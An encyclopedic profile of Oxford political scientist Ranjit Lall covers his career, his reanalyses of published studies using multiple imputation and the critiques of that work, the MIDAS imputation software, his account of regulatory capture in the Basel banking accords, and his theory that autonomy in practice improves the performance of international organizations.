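# Ranjit Lall, political scientist of international organizations

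## Who is Ranjit Lall, and what posts has he held?

Ranjit Lall is a political scientist at the University of Oxford who studies why some international organizations perform well and others badly. An international organization, which Lall also calls an "international institution", is a permanent body that states set up to pursue a shared task, such as the World Food Programme or the World Bank. His field is international political economy, the study of how politics and economics shape each other across borders. He has written on bank regulation, the performance of international organizations, oil and democracy, and, with eleven co-authors, the governance of artificial intelligence. He also works on statistical methods for handling missing data.

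### Education and posts

Lall took a first-class degree in Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Merton College, Oxford, where he won the Gibbs Prize for the best undergraduate thesis in politics. Before going to Harvard for a PhD in Government, he was an economist in the Bank of England's Financial Stability Directorate and an editorial writer at the Financial Times, which he joined as a Peter Martin Fellow. He was also a visiting research fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, according to an undated biographical note to his early paper on banking rules, *Why Basel II failed and why any Basel III is doomed* (2009). The note lists an article from 2012 and no doctorate, so he probably held the fellowship during his Harvard years, in 2012 or later.

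His biographies give no years for his BA, his PhD or the start of his next job, at the London School of Economics (LSE), but two prizes help date the PhD and the LSE job. He was still a doctoral candidate when he won a 2017 Leamer-Rosenthal Prize from the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS), according to BITSS's *Ranjit Lall*. He had the PhD and was an assistant professor at the LSE by the time the American Political Science Association (APSA) announced that he had won its 2019 Merze Tate Award for the best dissertation on international relations, law and politics. The dissertation, on the performance of international organizations, also won Harvard's Toppan Prize.

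In September 2022 Lall moved to Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, which announced his appointment as associate professor of international political economy. He was an associate member of Nuffield College, Oxford, at the time of the announcement. Since the move his college has been St John's, whose page *Professor Ranjit Lall* lists him as Tutorial Fellow in Politics, teaching international relations and international political economy to undergraduates and graduates.

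On 17 September 2026 DPIR (2026) announced that seven of its academics, including Lall, had received the title of full professor through Recognition of Distinction, an annual Oxford exercise for senior academics with a sustained record in research, teaching and service. Lall said it felt like "a shared recognition rather than an individual one". DPIR's *Ranjit Lall* and Lall's own home page, *Ranjit Lall*, list him as an associate professor, but the copies date from July and June 2026 respectively, before the change.

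### What to do about missing data

The 2017 prize was for open social science, roughly the practice of sharing data and methods so that others can check them. Lall became interested in the subject after having trouble getting data to replicate past studies. BITSS reports that by 2017 he had replicated 35 of them and published findings in two journals.

Cross-national data are full of gaps, because poor countries often cannot afford to collect figures and autocracies often prefer not to release them. Researchers usually handle this with listwise deletion, which drops every case with a gap in any variable. Lall instead favours multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values. A table of invented data shows the difference.

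| Country | Democracy score | Oil exports, % of GDP | Filled copy 1 | Filled copy 2 | Filled copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | missing | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| E | 2 | missing | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Average | | 4 (A to C only) | 6.8 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

Listwise deletion drops D and E and gives an average of 4, which describes only the three most democratic countries. Multiple imputation uses the pattern among A, B and C (less democracy goes with more oil) to draw values for D and E. It draws them three times because nobody knows the right values. The researcher runs the analysis on each completed dataset and averages the results, which gives 6.8.

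The margin of error then includes the spread between copies. The total variance is W + (1 + 1/m)B, where W is the average variance within the copies, B is the variance between their estimates, and m is the number of copies. Here B is 0.36 and m is 3, so the guessing adds 0.48 to the total variance. A researcher who filled each gap once and treated the guesses as fact would omit that term and understate the margin of error.

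Whether multiple imputation gives unbiased answers depends on why the values are missing. Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" when the gaps are unrelated to anything in the dataset, "missing at random" when they depend only on recorded values (here, the democracy score), and "missing not at random" when they depend on the missing values themselves, as they would if D and E were hiding their oil figures because the figures were high. Multiple imputation gives unbiased answers in the first two cases if the imputation model is sound, but it can give biased ones in the third.

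### The reanalysis of published studies

In his 2016 paper *How Multiple Imputation Makes a Difference*, Lall applied multiple imputation to other researchers' published work. He collected the 42 quantitative studies in comparative and international political economy that two leading journals, International Organization and World Politics, had published between July 2007 and July 2012. He excluded two that already used multiple imputation and one that had no missing data, and obtained datasets for 30 of the remaining 39. Only ten of the 39 datasets were available without writing to the authors, and almost a third of his requests for the others went unanswered.

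For each study, he reproduced the published result with the original data. He then filled in the missing values with Amelia II, a standard imputation program, making 16 completed copies of the data on average, and reran the main analysis. A result "disappeared" if at least half of the key coefficients that had been statistically significant at the 10% level lost significance or changed sign. For studies that had reported no effect, he checked whether at least half of the key coefficients became significant.

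Results disappeared in 14 of the 30 studies, weakened in four, strengthened in four, and showed no such change in eight. One of the 14 had found that World Bank loan programmes make government crises more likely, but with the gaps in its data filled, the programmes made crises less likely.

The 10% significance threshold is crude, since a coefficient that narrowly misses it counts the same as one that misses it by a wide margin. But in nine of the 14 studies at least three-quarters of the key coefficients missed it, and in four of them every one did. Listwise deletion had discarded 48% of eligible observations on average, and adding cases normally makes results more significant, so restoring them should have strengthened the original findings. Lall took the loss of significance as a sign that the discarded cases differed systematically from those kept. The countries left in were richer and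 more democratic, a skew he named "advanced democracy bias".

In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (Comparative Political Studies, 2017), Lall applied the same treatment to a single long-running dispute, over the idea that oil wealth is bad for democracy. He re-estimated seven studies of this "political resource curse", and two of them show how deletion can push results in opposite directions.

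Michael Ross's 2001 article, which started the statistical debate, found that oil hinders democracy. But 40% of its oil figures were missing, and deleting the incomplete cases removed many autocracies with little or no oil, which fit the theory poorly. With the gaps filled, the oil coefficient shrank from −0.030 to −0.007 in one model and lost significance in the other two. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported in 2011 that there was no resource curse. Their analysis omitted 33 oil-producing autocracies that support the theory, including every major producer that has never democratized. With the gaps filled, their positive coefficient on oil income turned negative and lost significance.

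A conditional version of the curse survived. Jørgen Andersen and Ross had proposed in 2014 that oil harms democracy, but only after 1980. Their coefficient for that period went from −0.147 to −0.203 and stayed significant. The explanation is that governments nationalized their oil industries in the 1970s and so gained revenue that had previously gone to foreign companies. Lall concluded that much of the controversy came from neglecting missing data.

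Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, describe research on the question as "still unresolved" and argue that scholars measure oil rents badly, a problem that imputation cannot fix. Lall's reanalysis also included a variable, government reliance on resource revenue, that had data for only 18 countries. Almost all of its values had to be filled in, and he said he put less weight on that result.

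### The critics

Political Analysis, which published the 2016 article, also published two replies to it. In one, *When Can Multiple Imputation Improve Regression Estimates?*, Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2018) disputed its premise. Lall had written that listwise deletion is unbiased only when data are missing completely at random. This is false for regression, where deletion leaves the coefficients unbiased as long as the gaps are unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the explanatory variables.

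In the invented table, the gaps depend only on the democracy score. A researcher who uses democracy to explain oil exports can safely delete D and E, because A, B and C still lie on the same line (if the line is straight). Deleting them is not safe if the researcher is using oil exports to explain democracy, because it selects cases by their outcome. Lall showed that countries with gaps are poorer and less democratic, but that alone does not mean the published coefficients are wrong.

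Krzysztof Pelc had a stake in this because he had written two of the 14 studies whose results disappeared. He was also among the scholars Lall thanked for sharing data. But the algebra supports the argument regardless of his stake. Arel-Bundock and Pelc also reworked one of the reanalysed studies and traced Lall's different result largely to nearly 90,000 added observations that were irrelevant to the theory and to five island nations with a combined population of about 430,000.

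Pepinsky (2018), in *A Note on Listwise Deletion versus Multiple Imputation*, tested a different claim, that imputation is the better choice even when data are missing not at random. He simulated datasets with a known true answer and deleted the lowest 20% of values of one explanatory variable. Over 1,000 runs, the interval around the listwise deletion estimate contained the true value 95.3% of the time, compared with 22.9% for multiple imputation, or 31.6% when the imputation program also had two variables that strongly predicted the missing one. Pepinsky chose this set-up as the best case for deletion, and the gap was smaller in his more complicated ones. He also removed values from real data on Indonesian elections, where the true coefficient for incumbency was 2.66. The median estimate was 2.68 with deletion and 0.87 with imputation.

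Lall partly anticipated this in a footnote to the 2016 article, which grants that deletion can be less biased when gaps in the explanatory variables are unrelated to the outcome, but adds that such conditions are rare in the real world. The disagreement is over how rare they are, which has to be settled study by study. The reanalysis establishes that many published results depended on how their authors handled missing data, but not that the new results are right. The oil paper is more convincing because its outcome is democracy and autocracies withhold data. Arel-Bundock and Pelc themselves name the resource curse as a case where there are "good reasons to worry" about deletion.

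### MIDAS

Lall does not seem to have published a separate reply. He went on to build a better imputation program, at first with Alex Stenlake. Their description of it first appeared publicly on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, as *A Python program for multivariate missing-data imputation that works on large datasets* (Gelman, 2018). The full version is *The MIDAS Touch* (2020), which Lall wrote with Thomas Robinson, then at Durham University. MIDAS stands for Multiple Imputation with Denoising Autoencoders.

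An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes its input through narrow layers and then rebuilds it, so that only the main patterns get through. A denoising autoencoder does this with input that the programmer has deliberately damaged. The idea behind MIDAS is to treat a missing value as one more piece of damage. It works like this:

1. The program turns categories into yes/no columns, rescales numbers to run from 0 to 1, records which cells were missing and sets those cells to zero.
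2. In each round of training it shuffles the rows into small batches, sets a random 20% of the inputs to zero as well, and switches off half of the nodes in the network's hidden layers (a technique called dropout, which keeps the network from memorizing the data).
3. The network outputs a rebuilt version of each row. The program measures the error only on cells whose true values it has, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce that error.
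4. After training, the program passes the whole dataset through the network several times, with different nodes switched off each time. Each pass gives a different set of values for the gaps, and so a different completed copy.

The copies then go through the same averaging as in the small table above. Lovedeep Gondara and Ke Wang had published a similar method in 2018, but Lall and Robinson say they did not know of it when they developed theirs.

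MIDAS's main advantage is speed. It ran 12 times faster than Amelia on a large American election survey cut to 400 columns, and Lall and Robinson estimated that Amelia would need more than 6,000 hours for the full survey, about 100 times as long as MIDAS. They also tested accuracy by blanking out cells in a nearly complete extract of the 1994 US census covering 48,842 people. MIDAS's typical error on numerical variables was around 30% lower than that of the next best program. Its lead on categorical variables was smaller, and disappeared when the gaps depended on the missing values themselves.

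Nobody can easily see how the network arrives at its guesses. One reader of Gelman's blog objected that missing data is "exactly where black box methods can develop pernicious biases". Stenlake conditionally agreed, but answered that many social scientists already use the older programs without understanding them. He said the aim was to beat listwise deletion for people without the time or knowledge to build a tailored model. The released software can hide known values and compare the network's guesses with them, though Lall and Robinson acknowledge that this check will not catch every problem. They also warn of poor performance on very small datasets.

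The paper repeats Lall's earlier position that imputation can still do well with data missing not at random if the dataset contains strong predictors of the gaps, which is the point the critics had disputed. It cites neither Arel-Bundock and Pelc nor Pepinsky, and its tests do not answer their criticisms. Listwise deletion does worst in a simulation where it mostly gets even the sign of the coefficients wrong, but the regression in that simulation omits the variable that causes the gaps, so the critics would also expect deletion to fail there. The census test evaluates the imputed values but not their effect on regression coefficients, where Pepinsky had found the problem.

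## Why did Lall think the Basel banking rules failed?

In his earliest publications, Lall asks why regulators who twice set out to make banks safer ended up with rules that, in his view, suited the largest banks. He first gave his answer in a 2009 working paper, with the fullest version in the article *From failure to failure* (2012).

The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors founded in 1974. National authorities decide whether to turn its standards into law. The committee's main tool is the capital requirement, the minimum share of its risk-weighted assets that a bank must fund with capital, mostly shareholders' equity. Capital absorbs losses that would otherwise make the bank insolvent. Banks usually prefer to borrow, because tax breaks and implicit government guarantees make debt cheaper than equity.

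The Committee's first accord, Basel I (1988), set banks' minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets, with weights that depended on the type of borrower. Corporate loans had a weight of 100%, so a loan of 100 million needed 100 million × 100% × 8% = 8 million of capital. Government bonds had a weight of 0% and needed none.

These weights were crude. A loan to a secure large company required as much capital as a customer's overdraft, which encouraged banks to lend to riskier borrowers, who paid higher interest. Banks also moved loans off their balance sheets through securitization, in which they pooled loans and sold investors claims on the pool. In 1998 the Committee announced that it would replace the accord.

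Its replacement, Basel II (2004), let large banks estimate credit risk with their own models, an approach known as internal ratings. Other banks used a standard approach based on the grades of credit rating agencies. In a 2006 impact study that Lall cites, banks using the advanced version of internal ratings needed up to 26.7% less capital than before, and banks on the standard approach needed 1.7% more. Here are those percentages applied to the corporate loan:

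| | Basel I | Own models, largest reduction | Standard approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital for a loan of 100 million | 8 million | 5.86 million | 8.14 million |
| Lending that 8 million of capital supports | 100 million | 136 million | 98 million |

This is only an illustration. The percentages describe banks' total requirements, not single loans, and 26.7% was the top of a range that started at 7.1%.

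### What the Committee wanted and what it got

Lall finds that Basel II achieved none of the three aims the Committee stated for it in 1999.

| Aim | Result, according to Lall |
|---|---|
| Keep at least the current level of capital in the system | An American study found that minimum requirements would fall by 15.5% on average for banks using their own models |
| Enhance competitive equality | Large banks gained an advantage over small ones, as 75% of more than 300 banks in an Ernst & Young survey expected |
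| Cover risks more comprehensively | The accord had no specific charge for credit derivatives and required very little capital for highly rated securitized loans |

The capital figures are forecasts made before Basel II took effect. In 2009 Lall went further and argued that the accord had helped cause the financial crisis, although Europe had begun enforcing it only in 2007 and the United States had not begun at all. He wrote that banks had adjusted in advance. His best example is the British mortgage lender Northern Rock, whose chief executive said it had raised its dividend in July 2007 because Basel II had left it with surplus capital. The bank collapsed soon afterwards. But the American housing boom had other causes, including low interest rates. The 2012 article leaves out the argument that Basel II helped cause the crisis.

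### The advantage of arriving first

Lall attributes the failure to regulatory capture, in which the interests being regulated control how the rules are made. He adds to the usual account by emphasizing timing. Bankers who know the regulators personally hear about the agenda before anyone else, so they can make proposals while the rules are still open. The Committee then spends years working out the details, and banks start paying for systems to comply. Each step makes it more expensive to start again. By the time small banks and developing countries learn what is planned, it is too late to change much.

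Lobbying early works only if nobody can reject the finished deal. Trade agreements usually need the approval of national legislatures, which can undo whatever an early lobbyist gained. Basel agreements may also need formal endorsement, but Lall argues that capital rules are too technical for legislators to scrutinize.

The first movers in Lall's account are the members of the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for large American and European banks. Peter Cooke, a former chairman of the Basel Committee, had co-founded the IIF. William McDonough, who chaired the Committee during most of the work on Basel II, had spent 22 years at a Chicago bank and was a close friend of the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara.

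Lall reconstructs the process from documents, press reports and interviews with participants. His main example is internal ratings. The IIF began lobbying for them in November 1997, ten months before the Committee announced its review. Regulators were sceptical, and the first draft, in June 1999, gave the idea only a few paragraphs. The IIF published a supporting report in February 2000, and by mid-2000 a Committee working group was developing the idea with the IIF. The second draft, in January 2001, set out the approach in full.

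Small banks objected only then, along with India's central bank and others from developing countries. When five large developing countries protested at a closed meeting in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process", according to an anonymous observer. The Committee made only minor changes to this part of the accord before publishing it in 2004.

Large banks also got their way on three other matters:

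- **Credit derivatives.** The Committee dropped a proposed extra charge in 2001 after lobbying by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association. A former member told Lall, "We went too far on capital relief for the trading book."
- **Market risk.** Banks kept the right to use their own value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a portfolio might lose over a given period. Bankers Trust had recently reported five days in one quarter on which its losses exceeded a limit that they should have exceeded on one day in a hundred.
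- **Securitization.** For banks using internal ratings, the risk weight on the safest claims fell from 20% in the first draft to 7% in the final accord. That cuts the capital for 100 million of such claims from 1.6 million to 560,000.

The securitization case does not fit the theory well. The Committee kept cutting securitization risk weights after 2001, when early decisions should already have been hard to change. Large banks, unlike small ones, seem to have been able to reopen the rules, so expertise or power may have mattered as much as timing.

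Some details of the evidence are also shaky. Lall links the acceptance of value-at-risk models in April 1995 to private talks that Dallara and the Committee's then chairman agreed to hold when they met at a social occasion that March. But according to his own 2009 paper, the Committee was studying the models throughout 1994.

Lall also quotes one interview differently in later work. In 2009, Lall quoted a community banker, interviewed that January, as saying that internal ratings were "already seen as the way to go" by the time small banks got involved. In *Reforming Global Banking Standards*, a 2011 book chapter, and in the 2012 article, the quotation is "already set in stone", which suits Lall's theory better. The banker may have said both, but Lall does not explain the difference.

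### The explanations he rejected

Duncan Wood had argued that American power shaped the accords in the interest of American banks. Lall replied that Congress had criticized American regulators for putting regional American banks at a disadvantage, and that Basel II favoured large banks wherever they came from.

Other scholars, including Daniel Tarullo, used Robert Putnam's idea of a two-level game, in which negotiators seek a deal that a broad coalition at home will accept. Lall thought the model was sound but did not fit Basel II. The agreement did not please a broad coalition at home, and it did not need to, because it faced no real vote there.

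Stephany Griffith-Jones and Avinash Persaud had already blamed the rules' failure on the influence of large banks. Lall agreed but thought they had only asserted regulatory capture, without explaining when it happens or why small banks in the same countries lose out.

Lall built most on the theory of Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods. They hold that rules serve the public only if the rule-making body is open and accountable, and the people whom bad rules hurt have information, well-resourced allies and a shared idea of what to do instead. Lall kept these conditions but objected that they leave out timing. If two groups are equally well organized, the one that arrives two years earlier will still have more influence.

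He also insists that early information is different from wealth. His evidence is that the five American banks with the most influence on Basel II held only 36% of the country's deposits. That is a weak argument, because five banks with over a third of all deposits have plenty of resources.

### Basel III

The 2009 paper's title called any Basel III "doomed". Lall wrote that the Pittsburgh summit of the G20, the group of large economies, had brought no more progress than earlier talks. Three months after the summit, the Committee published far-reaching proposals, and Lall later credited the G20 with forcing it to act. He fitted this into his theory by arguing that the G20's leaders answer to voters, so early access to them is worth less. He wrote that early access became a danger again when the Committee took over the details in 2010.

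As evidence, Lall again compares what the IIF asked for with what the Committee decided. The IIF wanted the leverage ratio, a limit on borrowing that ignores risk weights, to be non-binding. The Committee made it non-binding until at least 2018 and set it at 3%, which allows assets of 33 times a bank's core capital. In April 2010 the IIF called the tests behind a new liquidity rule "implausible", and the Committee relaxed them within months. The Committee also kept internal ratings, over the objections of credit unions and small American banks.

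Timing explains less about the most important number, the minimum common equity ratio. In June 2010, two months after the public comment period closed, the IIF issued its best-known warning, that an increase of two percentage points would mean more than nine million fewer jobs. In August the Committee's own study estimated the lost output at 0.38%, compared with the IIF's 3.1%. The Committee settled the ratio in September, so any influence from the IIF's forecast came late in the process.

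Whether the result was a failure is also debatable. The minimum rose from 2% to 4.5%, and a buffer that banks can draw on in bad times added another 2.5%. For the 100 million corporate loan, the equity required rose from 2 million to 7 million. Lall's 2012 table gives the new figure as 7%, but the table in his 2015 article gives 4.5%, without the buffer. He considered the increase too small because the ten largest banks had all held more than 9% before the crisis. Economists at the Bank of England, his former employer, wanted at least double what the Committee agreed. Lall relies more on a judgement about how much capital banks should have here than he did with Basel II, where he could point to aims that the Committee had set and missed.

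In the 2011 chapter, written while negotiations continued, Lall predicted what would happen to individual rules. Some of these predictions were safe because the Committee had already announced the changes in July 2010. He also expected the Committee to make the "countercyclical buffer", extra capital that banks build up in good times, non-binding. The 2012 article does not return to that prediction.

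### From bankers to accountants

The early papers do not explain why some bankers know the regulators so well. In 2015, Lall argued in *Timing as a source of regulatory influence* that regulators consult these bankers, hire them and give them work because few people outside the largest firms understand global finance well enough to help write its rules. He called this theory "technical elite networks" and meant it to apply wherever rules need expertise that only a few people have, including in pharmaceuticals and information technology.

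Lall also rejects a neo-Marxist explanation that banks win by threatening to move their business elsewhere. More than 100 countries had committed to Basel III, so banks had few other places to go.

To show that the theory works outside banking, Lall also applied it to the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body whose company accounting rules more than 120 countries had adopted by 2010. Large British and American auditing firms wanted companies to value assets at current market prices, while many firms in continental Europe preferred the original cost. Eight of the board's 14 founding members had worked for one of the big auditors.

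The clearest example is the rule on paying staff in shares. Kimberley Crook, on secondment from the auditor PwC, co-led a working group that recommended recording such pay at market value. The IASB then chose her to run its own project on the subject. European businesses objected to the draft, but the board adopted it almost unchanged in 2004.

A dispute over financial instruments went less smoothly. The IASB did not change its position when the French president, Jacques Chirac, protested, but European banks then persuaded the European Commission to leave the contested option out of EU law. A year later the Commission accepted a slightly modified version of the option. The auditors won most of what they wanted, but latecomers could still win concessions when the standard had to become law, a stage the theory treats as unimportant.

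### What other studies found

A study in the same journal issue as Lall's 2012 article reached a different conclusion. In *Transnational regulatory capture*, Young (2012) used archives and interviews to examine lobbying over Basel II. He agreed that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee but found that this access did not always bring them influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. In another article, he argued that lobbying had become harder for the industry since the crisis.

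Lall's method cannot rule this out. He studied provisions that he thought explained the accord's failure, and large banks won on all of them. His study therefore shows how large banks can win without measuring how often they do.

In a broader study, *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (2022), Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues recorded the positions of regulators and banks in five large countries on 30 issues from Basel II and III. The Committee negotiates in secret, so they took the regulators' positions largely from leaks to a trade publication, Risk.net.

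Their results support Lall on several points. All 36 objections they found from regulators matched an objection from the largest bank in the regulator's country. Small banks' views had no separate effect, even where those banks together had a larger share of the market. Regulators who had worked for large banks were the most likely to side with them.

But in another 83 cases, the largest bank objected and its regulator did not. That number is probably too high, because the researchers counted a regulator as not objecting whenever they found no stated position. They also found that the Committee had delayed, weakened or dropped only 11 of the 30 proposals.

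The study also suggests a different mechanism from Lall's, closer to a contest between countries. In 28 of the 36 cases, the regulator's home bank opposed the proposal more strongly than its foreign rivals did. Because the Committee needs unanimity, a regulator defending one national bank can hold up a rule for everyone. Howarth and Quaglia likewise trace disagreements over Basel III to differences between national banking systems.

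### Was Basel III doomed?

The forecast now looks too pessimistic. The leverage ratio became binding in 2018, so some of the changes Lall counted as dilution only delayed the rules. By the Committee's measure, large international banks' common equity rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% in 2021. Not all of that rise is due to Basel III, since investors and national regulators also wanted safer banks after the crisis.

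Lall's warning about internal ratings has held up better. When the Committee completed Basel III in December 2017, it kept internal ratings but added an "output floor", which stops banks' own models from reducing their total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure. For the corporate loan in the first table, 72.5% of 8.14 million is 5.90 million, barely more than the 5.86 million in the most generous case under Basel II. Even this floor met resistance. Haselmann and colleagues quote Andreas Dombret of Germany's central bank calling output floors "a reasonable approach" in 2015 and opposing them a year later.

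Governments have been slow to apply the final package. The European Union introduced most of it in January 2025, and Britain postponed its start to January 2027. American regulators proposed a version in 2023, large banks fought it, and the regulators said in 2024 that they would revise it.

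## What makes an international organization work, according to Lall?

Lall blames governments for the poor performance of international organizations, whereas his papers on banking blamed private lobbies for bad international rules. He made the argument about governments first in a 2017 article, *Beyond Institutional Design*, and then in a book, *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), which grew out of his doctoral research, according to the University of Oxford. Both define performance as how well an organization achieves its stated objectives and at what cost, but the article also includes responsiveness to a wide range of stakeholders.

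### The case against officials

Lall argues against what he calls "rogue-agency" theorists, who blame the failures of international organizations on their staff. Roland Vaubel and Axel Dreher argued that officials know more about their work than governments do and use this knowledge to enlarge their budgets and influence. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore described bureaucratic cultures in which staff come to treat rules as ends in themselves. Both accounts imply that an organization should perform better when governments control it closely.

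Lall objects that these theories predict trouble at every organization, so they cannot explain why some do well. Their supporters had also tested them on only one organization at a time, most often the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

### Jekyll and Hyde states

Lall's argument starts with what officials want. Even a selfish official who wants a bigger budget has a reason to do the job well, because donors prefer to fund organizations that look effective. Surveys and ethnographic studies also suggest that many officials believe in their organization's mission. Lall's argument requires only that officials' aims are, on average, closer to the organization's goals than governments' aims are.

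Governments start out with good intentions, since nobody would join an organization designed to serve one member. Later, a new government takes office or a programme starts to hurt a member's exporters, and the organization's money and reputation become useful for national ends. Lall calls this the "Jekyll and Hyde problem". Economists call it time inconsistency, where someone makes a sincere promise but later has reasons to break it. For example, a government that promises low inflation may be tempted to let it rise, so many countries leave interest rates to an independent central bank.

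Lall argues that an international organization works better when it has policy autonomy, the ability to set its agenda and run its work without individual states steering it to their own ends. It has more autonomy when its staff draft its policies and budget, no single state can veto its decisions, and some of its money comes from sources other than states.

Lall thinks founders cannot secure an international organization's autonomy just by writing it into the charter. A country's courts can protect its central bank, but nobody can force a powerful state to respect an international organization's rules. Founders also cannot foresee which decisions will hurt them, so they often grant more independence than they later want. Changing the rules usually takes a large majority, so going around them is easier. Lall therefore distinguishes autonomy on paper ("de jure") from autonomy in practice ("de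 facto"), and expects only the second to improve performance much.

### Alliances and stealth

According to Lall, autonomy in practice has two main sources. The first is alliances with actors above and below the state, such as charities, businesses and other international organizations, provided the alliances do not exist only for show. Partners who share the work have a stake in its success, so they lobby governments at home and supply money and expertise.

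The second source is work that outsiders find hard to follow. In the article this meant technically complex work, but in the book Lall widened it to any task that is hard for states to monitor, and called the advantage "stealth". Governments that cannot see what staff are doing find it hard to propose alternatives or to spot decisions that will hurt them. The table lists his examples and where each organization ranks among the 54 in the book's chart of average donor ratings.

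| Task | Cost to monitor | Lall's example | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting negotiations | Low | World Trade Organization | 14 |
| Checking compliance | Low | International Labour Organization | 48 |
| Technical assistance | Low | UN Industrial Development Organization | 50 |
| Designing policy conditions | High | IMF | 19 |
| Allocating money | High | World Bank | 1 |
| Running field operations | High | UNICEF | 15 |

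The World Trade Organization describes itself as "member-driven" but still ranks just above UNICEF. This one exception does not refute the general tendency, but it shows that an organization can get good ratings even when states control it closely.

Lall's banking papers raise a more basic worry. In those papers, technical complexity and close ties to outside experts let large banks shape the rules. In his book, he treats the same features as protecting the public interest, because he assumes that an organization's partners share its goals. He also argues that outside groups usually have only indirect influence because they lack formal representation, but the bank lobby shaped the Basel Committee's rules without having a seat on it.

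### Measuring autonomy and performance

Lall measured performance using evaluations of 53 organizations by five donor governments (Britain, Australia, Sweden, the Netherlands and Denmark). The British and Australian evaluators consulted governments, civil society, businesses and the organizations' own staff, and scored criteria such as results, cost-consciousness and transparency. Lall combined each government's scores into one index, except for Denmark, which gave a single overall rating.

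To measure autonomy, he surveyed the heads of all 53 organizations between 2013 and 2015 and compared their answers with the formal rules. The example below shows how an invented organization would score on the book's version of the index.

| | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff propose policies | Yes: 1 | No: 0 |
| Staff draft the budget | Yes: 1 | Yes: 1 |
| Staff set the governing body's agenda | Yes: 1 | Yes: 1 |
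| How the governing body decides | Majority vote: 1 | Unanimity: 0 |
| Donations from non-state actors | Allowed: 1 | 10% of contributions: 0.10 |
| Income it earns itself | Allowed: 1 | 5% of income: 0.05 |
| Total | 6 | 2.15 |

Some of the gap comes from the scoring, which gives a full point to a rule that permits donations, however little money arrives. The two rows about money account for 1.85 of the 3.85-point difference between the totals. The scoring probably also inflates Lall's finding that the rounded scores differed in almost four-fifths of the organizations.

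Lall reports a correlation of 0.35 between autonomy on paper and in practice, and calls it statistically insignificant. But by the standard test, a correlation of that size across 53 cases is significant at the 5% level. This matters little for the article, where he predicted a weak positive relationship, but it fits less well with the book, where he predicts no consistent relationship.

In Lall's main result, each extra point of autonomy in practice was associated with a performance score 0.11 higher, on a 0-to-1 scale that averages the five governments' ratings. An extra point of autonomy on paper was associated with a score 0.018 higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lall controlled for an organization's age, staff numbers and whether it has field offices. When Lall analyzed each government's ratings separately, autonomy in practice was significant for every government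 except Denmark, which had rated only 17 organizations.

Alliances and technical complexity both predicted autonomy in practice. But one of Lall's two measures of complexity was whether staff carry out independent research to support policy-making, which is itself close to a sign of autonomy.

In the book, Lall extended the data to 54 organizations and added ratings by the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), a group of donor countries. That gave him 293 yearly observations from 2008 to 2018. The pattern held, and the three tasks that are hard to monitor predicted more autonomy in practice.

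### Do donors reward what they like?

All the evaluations come from donors, who may give high marks to organizations that suit them. Lall replies that the five governments broadly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.49 between their ratings. The ratings also correlated with MOPAN's surveys of people in developing countries (0.44). He adds that bias would probably work against his theory, since donors would favour the organizations they control, which have the least autonomy.

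The evaluators used each other's work, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Lall's table of sources lists the British evaluation among the inputs to the Danish and Dutch ones, and most of the governments also drew on MOPAN's surveys. Donors may also prefer the same management practices. Of the 12 British indicators in the book, only two concern results, and the rest concern how an organization handles money, strategy and information. But the article also tested 18 indicators from four of the governments separately. Autonomy in practice was positively related to all of them and significantly related to 16, so the finding does not depend on one kind of score.

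### Does success earn autonomy?

Governments might also leave an organization alone because it is performing well. To account for this, Lall used technical complexity as an instrumental variable, meaning a third factor that affects autonomy but is presumably not affected by performance. He looked only at the part of autonomy that technical complexity predicts, and found that autonomy in practice was still associated with better performance.

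The method works only if complexity affects performance in no other way, which Lall acknowledges he cannot verify. This assumption is doubtful because his second measure of complexity is the share of senior managers with a relevant graduate qualification, and well-qualified managers might run an organization better regardless of how much freedom they have.

By the time he wrote the book, Lall had accepted that autonomy and performance affect each other. Good results deter governments from interfering, which gives staff more freedom, while poor results have the opposite effect. When he estimated both effects together, the effect of autonomy on performance was larger and more consistent. This account is more believable than a one-way effect, but it makes the size of each effect harder to estimate.

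### Two food agencies

Lall's best-known comparison is between the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP). Both are United Nations bodies in Rome that work on food security. They have nearly universal membership, and each had about 4,000 full-time staff at the time of the article. But the WFP had the eighth-highest score in the combined British and Australian ratings of 50 organizations, while the FAO had the fifth-lowest. The figures below are from the article.

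| | FAO | WFP |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes policy in practice | Committees of state delegates | Staff |
| Contributions from non-state actors | 12% | 15% |
| Income it earns itself | 3% | 5% |
| Partnerships that are purely symbolic | 58% | None |
| Partners' spending relative to its own | 7 times | 82 times |
| Administrative share of spending | About 20% | 7% |

The FAO's founders gave its director-general the right to propose policy and draft the budget. However, a senior FAO official told Lall, "The rules say one thing, but member states do something else." Western food exporters, especially the United States, soon feared that helping hungry countries would reduce their sales. They blocked a 1946 plan for a world food reserve, and in 1954 secured guidelines against food aid that displaced commercial imports. From 1980, rich countries that disliked developing countries' demands for more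 aid delayed or withheld contributions.

The WFP managed to resist the United States. During the Cold War it approved projects in Soviet allies, including Cuba and Vietnam, over informal American opposition. It later moved from shipping donors' surplus food to buying most of its food elsewhere, often close to where people needed it. The United States opposed that too, and a WFP official credited lobbying by charities such as CARE and Save the Children with changing the US position. This is Lall's clearest example of partners protecting an organization, although the official who credited the charities was the WFP's own partnerships coordinator.

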